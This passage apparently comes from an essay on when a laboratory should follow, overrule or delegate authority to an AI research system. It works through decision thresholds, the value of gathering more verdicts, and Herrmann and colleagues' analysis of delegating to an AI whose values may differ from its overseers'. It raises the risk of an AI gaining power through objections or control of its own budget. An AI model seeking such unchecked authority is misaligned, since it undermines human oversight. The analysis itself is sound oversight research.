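The developer would do better to make the decision easier to reverse, for example by first offering the model through its own servers, where it can withdraw access. If that cut the harm of wrongly following the dissent from 100 units to 2, the threshold would fall to 67%.

In the last row the dispute is reversed, and the lead wants to release the model while the AI researcher asks for more tests. Here a 1% chance that the objection is right justifies the delay, so the laboratory should usually agree to it even if the AI researcher has no record. The laboratory would need to limit how often such delays could happen, because an AI researcher that could delay any release by objecting would have a lot of power.

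A short correction window makes the problem harder. It leaves time for fewer verdicts, and it raises the threshold because mistakes are harder to undo.

### From one dispute to a standing grant

Letting an AI researcher decide future disputes by itself requires more than a favourable estimate for one dispute. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse when a person should delegate decisions to an AI system whose beliefs and values are uncertain. Like the threshold, their analysis compares the expected losses from each side's mistakes, but it averages over all the decisions that might arise.

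Delegating every possible decision requires a very strong condition called total trust. Whenever the person learns that the AI system expects some quantity to be at least t, the person must also come to expect at least t. Total trust is enough only if the two share the same values. If their values may differ, they must also be almost perfectly aligned. A good win rate can't establish either condition, because it is an average, and the AI system may still be badly wrong on some kinds of decision.

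Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. The person can accept some difference in values if the AI system knows enough more than they do. An example from Herrmann and colleagues shows how quickly a difference in values can outweigh extra knowledge. Alice can choose to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, and opening it gives her 2 on average. Bob also knows one of the two values the box doesn't contain. If he shared her values, letting him decide would give her about 2.33 on average. But he values every outcome either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal chances, which reduces her average to about 1.92, so she should decide for herself even though he is better informed.

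A record with agreed outcomes mostly measures how much the AI researcher knows. It may reveal little about the researcher's values, which could matter more once nobody can overrule the researcher. Authority also changes which decisions the researcher faces, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. The laboratory collects its record while people choose the projects and can reject any proposal, but an AI researcher that controlled its own budget could start projects unlike any in that record. It therefore makes sense to grant authority over one kind of dispute at a time, at first with a small budget.

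### When more cases are worth the wait

The laboratory needs only the 55% estimate to decide a single dispute, but it also needs the uncertainty around that estimate to decide whether to collect more cases. Suppose wrongly following the AI researcher wastes 300 hours and wrongly overruling it wastes 200. The laboratory should then follow it only if it is more than 60% likely to be right, so for now the laboratory should overrule it. Another 20 verdicts would change that policy only if at least 15 favored the AI researcher, which has about a 9% chance of happening.

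Even knowing the AI researcher's win rate exactly would save fairly little time here. There is a 23% chance that the rate is above 60%, in which case it averages about 64% and following the researcher would save about 19 hours per dispute. Given the 23% chance, the expected saving is about 4 hours per dispute, or roughly 1,000 hours over a year's 240 disputes.

Verdicts that will arrive anyway are worth waiting for, because overruling the AI researcher in the meantime is the better choice on current evidence. But 153 paired runs at up to 80 hours each would take about 12,000 hours, and the laboratory would need about 12 years to recover that time. If the stakes were ten times larger and the runs took no longer, it would recover the time in a little over a year. Large disputes usually need larger experiments, though, and the AI researcher must stay in use long enough for the laboratory to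 benefit.

Waiting is more valuable when a grant of authority would be hard to withdraw, because the laboratory can usually still make the grant next year. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could learn when to delegate by repeatedly trying both delegating and not delegating, and in their preliminary simulations this process settled on the best policy. They caution that such trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. A laboratory can safely use it to choose training settings, but not to learn when to hand over irreversible decisions.
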